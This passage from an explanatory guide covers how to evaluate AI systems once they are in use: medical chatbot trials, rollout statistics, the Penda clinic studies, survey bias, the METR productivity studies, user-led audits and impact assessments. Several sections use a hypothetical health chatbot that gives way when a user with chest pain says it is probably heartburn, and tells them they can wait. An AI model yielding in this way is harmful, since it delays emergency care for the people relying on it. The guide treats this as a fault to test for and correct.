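Most teams therefore cannot measure effects on rare outcomes. A trial with staged emergencies needs far fewer participants because every participant makes a relevant decision. If 60% of people without the chatbot choose to go to hospital, and each person makes one decision, the team needs only about 350 people per group to detect a rise to 70%.

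### A trial of medical advice from chatbots

The best-known trial of this kind, by Bean and colleagues, involved 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common complaints and revised each one until they agreed which of five actions was right, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider.

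The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot based on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), without knowing which. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and mostly used a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, said what they would do, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each group gave 600 answers.

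Across the trial, participants chose the right course of action 43.0% of the time, with no significant difference between any chatbot group and the control group. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on a difference is nearly six percentage points, so the chatbots may have had a small benefit or harm. Participants in all groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. The control group did better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high as those of the chatbot users (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

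The same models did far better by themselves. Given the full scenarios, they chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases on average and nearly always named a relevant condition. The researchers then checked how often each model mentioned one while talking to a participant:

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
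| Model mentions one in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

GPT-4o's score fell 29 points between the full scenario and the conversation, partly because participants left out symptoms and partly because the model misread what they wrote. It fell at least another 31 points between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were relevant. Of the conditions participants put in their answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they chose hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

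The scoring exaggerates the second loss somewhat. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, which favours answers that name more conditions, and participants named only 1.33 on average. This affects the comparison with the control group less, since both groups answered the same question. The researchers also registered that comparison in advance, whereas they added the tests of the models alone later.

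Neither of two cheaper methods would have predicted the result. The researchers scored the models on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, taken from the MedQA dataset. These scores were largely unrelated to how participants did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on a topic where its users scored below 20%. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and they found different scenarios hard. Their choices also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one.

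The trial appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, but the researchers had collected the data between August and October 2024, so all three models were old by the time it was published. A newer model might prompt users for the missing symptoms, or recommend one course of action more clearly. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether people using them would do better. AI summaries in search results were also still limited in 2024, whereas a control group told to search the web today would probably get some of its advice from a language model.

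More recent trials don't establish whether Bean and colleagues' result holds for current models. Tan and colleagues ran their trial from November 2025 to May 2026, but they used a model from 2025, and their participants were preparing for an appointment instead of deciding whether they needed one. Chen and colleagues studied patients who had already booked an appointment. Bean and colleagues' result is therefore a good reason for an operator with a current model to run its own trial, but weak evidence of what that trial would find.

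### ChatBench

The gap between a model's score and its users' results also appears outside medicine. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from a standard test set. It compared the accuracy of people alone, two models alone, and people helped by each model. When the models answered alone in their own words, GPT-4o scored 25 points higher than the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. With users, its lead shrank to 9 points, or to 5 if people had first tried the question themselves. A company that chose between the two models by their scores alone might therefore pay for a much larger advantage than its users would get.

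In this study, people who had first tried a question alone corrected 54% of their wrong answers with a chatbot's help and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. This benefit doesn't contradict the medical trial. ChatBench compares people who have a chatbot with people who have only their own knowledge, whereas Bean and colleagues' control group could search the web. ChatBench participants could also copy the full question into the chat, although only 34% of conversations matched what a benchmark assumes, with the user asking the question almost word for word and submitting the model's answer.

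### Staged rollouts

An operator that can't run a conventional trial may still be able to introduce the system in stages, with some clinics getting it this month and others later. The clinics still waiting serve as the comparison. If the operator draws the order by lot, this is a randomised trial in which every clinic eventually gets the system. If it chooses the order for practical reasons, evaluators often use a method called **difference-in-differences**.

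Suppose some clinics get an AI assistant and others don't yet, and the team measures the share of visits with a clinical error:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinics with the assistant | 20% | 15% | −5 points |
| Clinics without it | 20% | 18% | −2 points |
| **Estimated effect** | | | **−3 points** |

Errors also fell by two points in the clinics without the assistant, perhaps because of new guidelines or a quieter season. Subtracting that change from the five-point drop in the first row leaves three points to credit to the assistant.

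The method also works if the groups start at different levels. If the first group's error rate had gone from 24% to 19%, it would have ended up higher than the second group's. Comparing only the final figures would then have made the assistant look harmful, but the estimated effect would still be −3 points.

This depends on the assumption of **parallel trends**, which is that without the assistant, errors in both groups would have changed by the same number of points. The team can't observe what would have happened, but it can compare the groups' trends in earlier months. Suppose that in the half-year before the rollout, errors fell from 22% to 20% in the first group and stayed at 20% in the second. The first group was already improving faster, possibly because the operator had started with its best-managed clinics. If that two-point difference continued after the rollout, the assistant's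 effect was only about one point.

A team should plot both groups for as many earlier periods as it has. It can also repeat the calculation for an outcome the assistant can't affect, such as errors in a department that doesn't use it, where the estimated effect should be close to zero. Passing these checks makes the assumption more credible without proving it, because something else, such as a new manager, may change in one group at the same time as the rollout. The interval around the estimate also has to reflect the number of clinics. With one clinic in each group, a team can't separate the assistant's effect from anything else that makes the two clinics' results diverge, even with data from 50,000 visits.

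In a rollout with many stages, the early clinics may still be improving when later ones start, so it is safer to compare each new clinic only with those still waiting.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a staggered introduction of this sort, using data on 5,172 customer-support agents. Agents with access to an AI assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced and most skilled got only slightly faster, and the quality of their work declined a little, which a company would miss if it looked only at the average.

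### An AI assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, randomised its rollout of AI Consult, a tool that uses GPT-4o to read a patient's record as the clinician fills it in. The tool shows a green light if it finds no problem, a yellow light for moderate concerns and a red alert for serious ones. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert before going on. Clinicians still make every decision.

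Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the results. From late January to mid-April 2025, a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics had access to the tool. The analysis covers 57 clinicians with it, 49 without it and almost 40,000 visits. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which group they came from. The reductions in errors, compared with clinicians without the tool, were:

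| Errors in | First month | Main period, from March |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

In the main period, this comes to one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

A change in how clinicians responded to alerts plausibly explains the difference between the columns. The tool also ran silently for clinicians without access and recorded the alerts they would have seen. At first, both groups finished 35–40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, so clinicians with the tool were often missing or ignoring its warnings. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, appointed a champion in each clinic, and sent clinicians their own figures, compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% in the group with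 the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other. The 13% and 16% therefore reflect the tool and the coaching together, and a clinic that only installs the software should expect smaller effects.

There are other reasons for caution. OpenAI funded the study, and its staff carried it out with Penda's. The doctors judged written records, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could lower the measured error rate without changing what happens to patients. They also agreed only modestly on which visits contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29), though such disagreement between blinded raters usually makes a real difference harder to detect. When language models rated the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was 19–22%, so a team relying only on those ratings would have reported a considerably larger benefit.

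Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those it reached, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance.

Agweyu and colleagues measured patient outcomes in the trial whose sample size is calculated above. Between April and July 2025 they enrolled 9,691 patients seen by 103 clinicians at Penda's 16 clinics, again randomly assigning half of the clinicians to use AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned referral to hospital or a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

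Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the group with the tool and 2.0% in the control group. But the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. In absolute terms, the tool may have prevented up to 13 failures per 1,000 patients or caused about one. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but is compatible with a modest benefit or none.

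As in the earlier study, the clinicians' records improved. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the records of clinicians with the tool. Spending on antibiotics was about $0.15 lower per patient, while running the model cost $0.04, excluding the cost of building and maintaining the tool. The panel rated 918 of 1,000 red alerts as safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. None of the 33 hospitalisations and deaths appeared to result from the tool, but the researchers cite simulations showing that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in such rare events.

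Together, the two studies are good evidence that AI Consult improves what clinicians write down and fair evidence that it improves their decisions, but they don't show that patients recover better.

### What goes wrong after release

Once a system is public, it is hard to find a control group that doesn't use it or something similar. Even Penda's clinicians had been able to use an earlier version of AI Consult since February 2024 and did so in about 60% of visits, so many in both control groups had probably already learned from it. Suppose a health chatbot improves an outcome by 10 points for those who use it, but only 70% of the group with access use it, and 30% of the control group use a similar product. The difference between the groups will be only (0.7 − 0.3) × 10, or 4 points, and the trial will need about six times as many people as one in which everyone followed their assignment.

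An operator can avoid the problem by randomising something it still controls, such as a new feature or an invitation to use the chatbot. For the decision about chest pain, it could run a trial entirely among chatbot users. It would randomly pass half of those who mention chest pain to a nurse, let the chatbot answer the other half, and compare how soon those who needed emergency care got it. Such a trial would need ethical approval and an independent committee with the power to stop it. The committee for the Kenyan trial first reviewed safety after 1,000 patients.

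**Contact between groups** can also hide part of the effect. A clinician with an AI assistant may pass on what they learned from it to a colleague in the control group, which makes the groups more alike. At Penda, a configuration error also briefly gave some control clinicians access to the tool. Assigning whole clinics reduces contact but requires more patients. The design effect is roughly 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of patients per unit and *ρ* measures how alike patients within a unit are. With 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, *ρ* is about 0.006. If patients of the same clinic were equally alike, assigning 16 clinics with 600 patients each would raise the design effect to about 4.4 and nearly triple the required sample.

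Chen and colleagues tested directly whether doctors changed their habits after seeing patients who had consulted the chatbot. They randomly divided the doctors into two groups, then offered the chatbot to a random half of the patients in one group and to none in the other. Any change in the first group's habits would have shown up among their patients who weren't offered the chatbot, but none did. However, only 17% of the patients offered the chatbot used it, so only about one in twelve of these doctors' patients had consulted it. Doctors might well adapt if most of their patients used it.

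Effects also change over time. People may try a new tool eagerly and then lose interest, so a two-week trial can overstate its value. At Penda, by contrast, a trial that ended after the first month would have found little effect on diagnosis or treatment. In the Chinese hospital, patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 points more likely to have a diagnostic test in the months after the experiment, while the fall in prescriptions faded. Reporting the effect for each week or month since people first got access helps show these changes.

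Dropout can undo the benefit of random assignment if different kinds of people leave each group. Someone whose chest pain turned out to be a heart attack may be too ill to fill in a questionnaire. In Tan and colleagues' trial, the survey 14 days later covered only 95 of 866 conversations, 22 of them from the control group, which is too few to show much about the appointments themselves. Penda's phone calls in the first study reached about 39% of patients in each group. Equal response rates are reassuring, but the patients who didn't answer could still have been sicker in one group than in the other.

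More persistent follow-up greatly reduces the number of patients lost. In the later Kenyan trial, research assistants kept phoning patients they hadn't reached, and lost touch with only 90. But 61 of those were in the group with the tool, and each group had only about 100 treatment failures, so a few failures among the missing patients could shift the estimate. Hospital or pharmacy records don't depend on patients answering the phone, so they are a better source where the team can get permission to use them.

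Finally, the system may change during the trial. Penda adjusted its alert thresholds and instructions in the first month, and the researchers sensibly based their main results on the period after that. If everyone in a randomised trial gets an update on the same day, the comparison remains fair, but the overall result is an average over two versions. An update is a bigger problem in a staged rollout. If the second wave of clinics starts with a better model than the first, the team can't tell whether better results came from the model or from differences between the clinics.

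Automated tests can show how much a model update matters. *Conversational Interaction for LLM-Based Clinical Text-to-SQL* (2026) studied a tool that lets healthcare staff query a database in ordinary language. The researchers had chosen GPT-5.2 after a pilot, but then GPT-5.4 came out, so they ran 45 fixed questions five times on each model. The new model was more accurate and 44% faster on average, and they switched to it before the main study began. A team whose trial is already under way can run the same kind of test. It should split the results at the update if the answers have clearly changed; otherwise, pooling the two periods is usually reasonable.

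## Asking users and affected people what happened

A trial measures only the outcomes its designers chose beforehand. A team that compares how soon people with chest pain reach hospital won't learn that some users read the chatbot's answer aloud to persuade a stubborn father to go, or that others ignore it because they are afraid of the ambulance bill. The simplest way to find out is to ask people. Their answers are useful for finding harms and benefits that nobody listed, but much less reliable for judging how common those are or what caused them.

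| Method | What it adds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Survey** | Rough shares across many people and groups | Those who answer differ from those who don't, and fixed options leave little room for surprises |
| **Interview** | The order of events, and the reasons people give for what they did | People forget, or tell a neater story than the real one |
| **Diary** | Small events written down within hours, and changes over weeks | Keeping it is a chore, so people drop out |
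| **User-led audit**, in which users test the system themselves and report what seems harmful | Faults that people recognise from their own lives | Participants tend to search where the examples point them |
| **Complaints and incident reports** | New or serious faults, from people nobody had to recruit | Most people with a problem never report it |

Interviewing before surveying is usually best, because interviews reveal answer options the team wouldn't have thought of. Complaints need no planning and can be the earliest warning of a problem, as they were when Anthropic's coding tool got worse.

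### From recruitment to a countable test

1. Recruit for variety. For chest pain, the team needs people who went to hospital, people who stayed at home, people who gave up on the chatbot halfway and people who asked on someone else's behalf.
2. Ask about one real occasion and go through it in order, with the conversation on the screen if the participant agrees. Leave general opinions until the end.
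3. Transcribe the interviews and give each relevant passage a code, which is a short label close to what the person said, such as "told it the pain was probably heartburn".
4. Have a second person code some of the same transcripts, and discuss the differences.
5. Group the codes into themes, then go back to the transcripts and look for cases that don't fit.
6. Continue until new interviews stop producing new themes. If the money runs out first, say so in the write-up.

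Sorting interview data into themes takes a lot of work. In *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2023) interviewed 12 practitioners at nine technology companies. They drew some 1,125 codes from about 15 hours of recordings, then grouped them into 271 themes, then 59, then 15 and finally three. Each round of grouping involves judgment, so another team might have ended up with different themes.

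To measure a theme in a test, the team has to define an event, a denominator and a rule for what counts as a failure. Suppose several interviewees say that the chatbot told them to go to hospital, they replied that it was probably just heartburn, and the chatbot agreed that they could wait. The event is a user offering a harmless explanation, without reporting any new symptoms, after the chatbot has told them to go to hospital now. The denominator is the number of conversations in which this happens. The chatbot fails if its next answer recommends anything less urgent.

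Two people should apply this definition to the same few dozen conversations to check that they agree. The team can then use a model grader to look for the pattern in stored conversations, and add the heartburn message to every scripted emergency. Other themes are harder to turn into automated tests. For example, no automated test can detect fear of an ambulance bill if users never mention it to the chatbot, but the team can ask about it in a survey.

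### What a small sample can show

Interviews with 20 people show little about how often something happens. If six of them describe the heartburn exchange, the 95% interval for the share of users who had it runs from 12% to 54%, and even that assumes the team picked the 20 at random and asked all of them about it. It would be a mistake to report that "30% of users" had this experience.

But interviews can show that something happens and how. If one interviewee's stored conversation confirms their account, it shows that the chatbot can back down and what made it do so. Twenty interviews are also likely to uncover common problems. If a problem affects 10% of users, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 randomly chosen users has had it. For a problem that affects 1% of users, the chance is only 18%, so 20 interviews that don't mention a rare harm are only weak evidence that it is absent.

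### Who answers

Surveys reach more people, but a large sample can still be badly wrong. Suppose the operator emails 10,000 users and 5% reply. In truth 20% of users are dissatisfied, and dissatisfied users reply twice as often as the others:

| | Users | Response rate | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 2,000 | 8.33% | 167 |
| Everyone else | 8,000 | 4.17% | 333 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **5%** | **500** |

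In the survey, 167 of 500 respondents (33%) were dissatisfied, which is 13 points above the true share. The usual 95% interval, 29% to 37%, doesn't include the true share. Emailing ten times as many people would narrow the interval without correcting the overestimate.

If the team knew that dissatisfied users were *k* times as likely to reply, it could correct the observed share *o*:

true share = *o* / (*o* + *k*(1 − *o*))

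With *k* = 2, this gives 20%. But the team doesn't know *k*. The same replies give 14% if *k* is 3, and 50% if satisfied users instead reply twice as often.

A better solution is to pick perhaps 200 of the non-respondents at random and keep phoning until nearly all have answered, which improves the estimate more than sending thousands of extra emails. If 39 of them (19.5%) are dissatisfied, the combined estimate is 0.05 × 33.3% + 0.95 × 19.5%, or about 20%.

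Ratings inside a product have the same problem, often more severely. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of a coding assistant clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only about 2% of conversations. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite a deployed system in which 34% of ratings were positive, although an estimated 83% of answers were good. The 83% is a corrected estimate, so the exact gap is uncertain.

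Morandi and Viswanathan propose a correction that groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all use. In simulations, its estimates were off by 4 to 13 points, compared with 25 to 43 for the plain average. However, the method requires a rough estimate of how much more often unhappy users respond. Comparable methods without that estimate were off by 22 to 33 points, so statistical corrections can't fully replace phoning users.

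The bias can make a system look better or worse. Sharma and colleagues suspect that people who rate Claude's answers have had unusually good or unusually bad experiences. Long surveys can also lose occasional users. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey about AI chat assistants, 81.4% of the people who finished reported daily use, compared with 28.7% of those who stopped partway. Satisfaction with ChatGPT did not differ significantly between the two groups, but only 20 of the people who stopped had rated it.

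### What people can and can't judge about themselves

People who answer honestly may still be wrong about what a system has done for them. The clearest evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) followed 16 developers through 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers listed their tasks and forecast how long each would take. The researchers then randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task.

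| | Change in time per task when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| **Measured** | **19% more** (95% interval 2% to 39% more) |

Outside experts did worse than the developers, with economists forecasting 39% less time and machine-learning specialists 38% less.

The measured times also came from self-reports, since the developers wrote down how long each task took. The researchers had screen recordings of much of the work, and when they analysed how developers spent their time, they left out recordings that differed from the reported time by more than 20%. The developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged how doing a task one way compared with doing the same task the other way, which they hadn't experienced.

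For the health chatbot, this means asking "When did the pain start, and when did you leave for hospital?" instead of "Did the chatbot get you there sooner?" The team can then compare these times across randomly assigned groups.

The developers' own accounts still helped explain the result. The researchers used interviews, surveys, coded notes and the recordings to examine 21 possible causes, and found evidence for five, including unreliable AI output and the developers' deep familiarity with their projects. When they could use AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it prompting, waiting and reviewing. The researchers warn that their follow-up questions may have influenced some answers.

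The 19% slowdown applies to experts using early-2025 tools on large, familiar projects, so it is a poor guide to the effect of today's tools. The gap between how fast the experts felt they worked and their measured speed is a longer-lasting reason to be wary of self-reports, though its size may well differ in other settings.

### When nobody wants to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they don't trust its results. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might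 have to do them without AI. Another developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was banned.

A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder too. Developers who ran several AI agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken, which made even this simple kind of self-report less reliable.

The returning developers took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took an estimated 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the missing people and tasks are probably the ones AI helps most.

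Surveys avoid this problem, since nobody has to give anything up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the value of their work were 1.4 to 2 times as high as without it. One likely reason is that people use AI for less valuable tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a nice-to-have dashboard. Asking only about speed would have suggested a considerably larger benefit.

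There are good reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Other survey teams could easily check extreme answers against outside evidence in the same way.

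A study can also compare two AI systems, so that every participant gets one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight. This design solves the recruitment problem and makes the tasks comparable, but it measures the benefit of a newer model rather than the benefit of having AI.

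### WeAudit

Interviews and surveys rely on people remembering problems, while user-led audits ask them to look for problems. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a website for auditing image generators in six steps. Participants explore prompts, inspect the images, reflect on them in light of their own experience and report anything harmful. Other people then discuss and verify the reports.

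The site can show the results of two prompts side by side. Participants use its report form to describe what they saw, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the problem were fixed. The last answer is mainly meant to clarify the complaint.

Forty-five students at a US university used the site to audit Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They spent 40 minutes testing it and could then use the discussion forum for three weeks. They submitted 164 reports, and 17 students posted 62 comments. About three-quarters of the reports compared two or more prompts. One participant saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until comparing them with the images of "Indian people", which were of much higher quality. Another found that the generator drew huge houses for white Americans and small, dark ones for African Americans.

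But the students' searches were fairly narrow. Race and gender made up 69% of the tags for affected groups, even though the site pointed out neglected topics. Students who looked at more of the site's worked examples reported more problems per prompt, but many of their reports were close variations on those examples. The study also had no group using a plain interface, so it doesn't show how many of these problems the students would have found without WeAudit.

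Deng and colleagues then showed the reports to ten people who evaluate generative AI in industry. They especially valued explanations of who might be harmed and why, and several said they would fix problems sooner if other users had reacted with surprise. One reason was that surprise suggests a problem could attract bad publicity, which isn't the same as being serious. The evaluators also wanted a severity rating and tools for handling thousands of reports. Dozens of the reports were hard to interpret, partly because the form didn't ask what the images were for.

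All ten thought the reports would help them reduce harms, but none tried to use one to fix a live product. Their answers are evidence that the reports are understandable and interesting, and weaker evidence that companies would act on them.

### Why companies struggle to use the findings

The practitioners in the 2023 interviews had tried involving users in real audits and described several obstacles. The most basic was recruitment. Teams often relied on personal contacts, so they couldn't reach communities where they knew nobody. One team invented fictional users instead, but found that these reflected only what the team already believed.

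It was also hard to combine the reports. When workers label data, a company can usually discard labels from someone who disagrees with everyone else, but in an audit that person may be the only one who recognises an insult. This problem arose when 84 paid reviewers checked WeAudit's reports. In a few cases, most reviewers couldn't see why an image was harmful, while every member of the research team could. The researchers suspect that these reports came from people whose backgrounds were rare among the reviewers. A sensible rule is to use votes to check whether a report is clear, and to have someone with relevant experience judge whether the harm is real.

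Managers wanted numbers. When developers asked one practitioner what percentage of users were unhappy, the practitioner could offer only "a complex story", and a manager said this was counterproductive. Turning a theme from the interviews into a test with countable results helps, because the team can answer the question without claiming that the interviews measured a rate.

Other obstacles have little to do with method. Six of the 12 worried that users would publicise what they found, and eight said their companies prioritised some users over others. One attributed this to "yelling power", saying a complaint from a famous research institute would come before one from a community-college student. All 12 were based in the US. Deng and colleagues describe them as passionate about the issue, so companies with less committed staff may well do worse.

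### People who never touch the system

People who are affected by a system but don't use it are the hardest to hear from. One practitioner described a "vicious cycle" in which data scientists wanted large-scale evidence before approving studies of marginalised groups, but no such evidence existed because nobody had counted these groups as users. Another worked on software that predicts who will donate to an institution. The team talked to donors from minority backgrounds, who were missing from the database, and only then realised that its data favoured rich white people. It then changed its approach to the model.

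To find such people, a team has to start from records of the decision or service, not from a list of the system's users:

- **Rejected applicants:** The employer's recruitment records contain their contact details. The team should draw a random sample, including people the software turned down within minutes, and have an outside researcher contact them so that they don't fear for their next application. Job centres and disability organisations can help find people who never managed to finish the form.
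- **Patients of a clinician who uses AI:** The clinic's appointment list is the place to start. Many patients won't know that the clinician used AI, so the team should ask what the clinician did and how they felt afterwards. With consent, it can link the answers to the tool's log and put the same questions to patients whose clinicians don't have the tool.
- **People who still phone the nurse line:** Call records include those who hung up while waiting. Letters and posters can reach people without internet access, whom an online survey would miss.

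Complaint counts are a poor substitute for asking people, because someone who never saw the system has to learn that it was used and suspect a mistake before complaining. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 people. If 30% know that the employer used software, 20% of those suspect a mistake and 10% of those complain, the employer receives six complaints. Another employer that makes just as many mistakes but tells every applicant about its software would receive 20, so the more open employer would look more than three times as bad.

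Some complaints also get lost, as most of the test calls to New York's hotline did. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system is harmless, especially if few people know about it. Even one detailed complaint can be useful, because the team can look for the same fault in other cases.

Rejected applicants can describe a video interview that cut them off because of a stammer, or a form that wouldn't accept a gap in their career, but they usually can't tell whether they were better qualified than the people who got interviews. To find wrongful rejections, the team could mix a random sample of rejected applications with accepted ones and have experienced recruiters judge them all without seeing the software's decisions.

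## Carrying out an impact assessment on a system already in use

An impact assessment has to cover everyone a system affects, while interviews, logs and trials each cover only some of those people. The official forms are mostly designed for use before launch, when assessors have to guess. For a system already in use, assessors can replace many of those guesses with counts. They also have to consider what would happen if the operator withdrew the system, because switching off a chatbot that people rely on would hurt some of them.

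### The steps

1. **Describe the system and its purpose.** Record the version, the standing instructions and what the system replaced. Draw a sample of conversations to see what people really use it for, which may not be what the operator intended.
2. **List the affected groups.** Start with users, then add the people they ask about, the people who still depend on the service the system replaced, and the staff whose work it changes.
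3. **Trace how each group could gain or lose.** Write each route as a chain of events that someone could check, such as "the chatbot accepts heartburn as the explanation, the user stays at home, and treatment starts hours late". An entry that just reads "safety risk" is too vague to check.
4. **Judge severity, likelihood, scale and reversibility**, for gains as well as losses.
5. **Record the evidence and the gaps.** Mark each judgement as measured, reported by people or guessed.
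6. **Decide on measures.** Give each one an owner, a deadline and an indicator that would show whether it worked. The team can also decide to accept a risk, but a named person should sign for it.
7. **Set the dates and events that trigger a review.** Typical events are a new model, a new group of users, a serious injury, or a failure rate that crosses a set limit.

Two people should rate each route separately before they compare notes, and at least one of them should come from outside the product team. Some of the affected people should also read the list of routes and add to it.

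### Severity and likelihood

People mean very different things by "unlikely", so it helps to attach rates to the levels. This scale would work for the health chatbot:

| Level | Severity, for the person affected | Likelihood, per person or use exposed |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Brief annoyance | Under 1 in 100,000 |
| **2** | Lost time, worry or discomfort that passes within days | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
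| **3** | Illness or loss that needs treatment or help, with full recovery | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| **4** | Lasting injury or serious financial loss | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| **5** | Death or permanent disability | Over 1 in 100 |

The team should agree to rate the worst outcome that is reasonably likely. Otherwise one assessor will rate the typical case and another the worst one, and they will seem to disagree about the facts. The same levels can be used to rate gains, by describing the harm a person avoids.

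Scale is the number of people affected, roughly the exposure multiplied by the likelihood. Reversibility is whether anyone can undo the harm, and how quickly. An employer that wrongly rejects an applicant can at least reconsider them for the next vacancy, but doctors cannot restore dead heart muscle.

### Two rows, before and after

Suppose the chatbot has 200,000 conversations about chest pain a year. (All the figures in this example are invented.) One row of its assessment covers users who have an emergency, get advice that is not urgent enough, and wait to seek care.

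| | Forecast before launch | Revised after a year of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity** | 5 | 5 |
| **Likelihood** | 2: about 1 in 20,000 conversations | 4: about 2 to 3 in 1,000 conversations |
| **Scale** | 10 people a year | 320 to 640 people a year |
| **Reversibility** | None, if heart muscle has died | The same |
| **Evidence** | Scripted cases and clinicians' opinions | Stored conversations that clinicians checked; a questionnaire two days later |
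| **Gaps** | How real users describe their pain | How many would have waited without the chatbot; users under 18 |
| **Measures** | A warning under every answer | The chatbot stops backing down when users suggest heartburn; a nurse calls back |
| **Review** | After 12 months | After every update, or if the rate passes 1 in 1,000 in any month |

The revised scale of 320 to 640 cases a year combines two findings. Clinicians who checked conversations estimated that 0.4% to 0.8% contained a missed emergency, or 800 to 1,600 a year. In the questionnaire, 40% of the people who had received advice that missed an emergency said they waited. If only 50 people answered, the true range is wider, but it is still far above the forecast of ten. The forecast was so low because the scripted cases listed every symptom in the first message and nobody had thought of the heartburn exchange.

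These people waited after getting bad advice, though some of them would have waited anyway. The operator should still fix the heartburn fault now, because it could lead to a death and fixing it takes little work.

The other row covers people who phone the nurse line.

| | Forecast before launch | Revised after a year of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Direction** | Gain: shorter waits | Loss: longer waits |
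| **Severity** | 1 | 2 for most callers, up to 5 for a few |
| **Likelihood** | 5: nearly every caller | 5: 1 caller in 10 hangs up, up from 1 in 20 |
| **Scale** | 60,000 calls a year, with the average wait down from 12 minutes to 9 | 48,000 calls a year, with an average wait of 19 minutes and 4,800 hang-ups, up from 3,000 |
| **Reversibility** | Easy | Easy to hire nurses, but not to help someone who gave up while seriously ill |
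| **Evidence** | The clinic manager's estimate | Call records and interviews with callers |
| **Gaps** | Whether the clinic would keep its nurses | Whether callers who hung up found help; why the clinic cut staff |
| **Measures** | None | Restore a nurse shift; answer callers with chest pain first |
| **Review** | None set | If the average wait exceeds 15 minutes for two weeks |

The assessors correctly predicted that people would make fewer calls. But the clinic then cut its nurses by a third while calls fell by only a fifth, so each remaining nurse had 20% more calls. A team that looked only at the chatbot would have missed this, because the clinic's staffing decision caused the harm. The clinic might have made the cut anyway for budget reasons, so the team should ask the clinic before attributing the cut to the chatbot.

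The severity entry in the revised column mixes two groups. Most people who hang up lose some time, but a few may be having a heart attack, so the team should give emergencies their own row. The team should also keep its old forecasts when it revises the assessment, so it can check how accurate they were.

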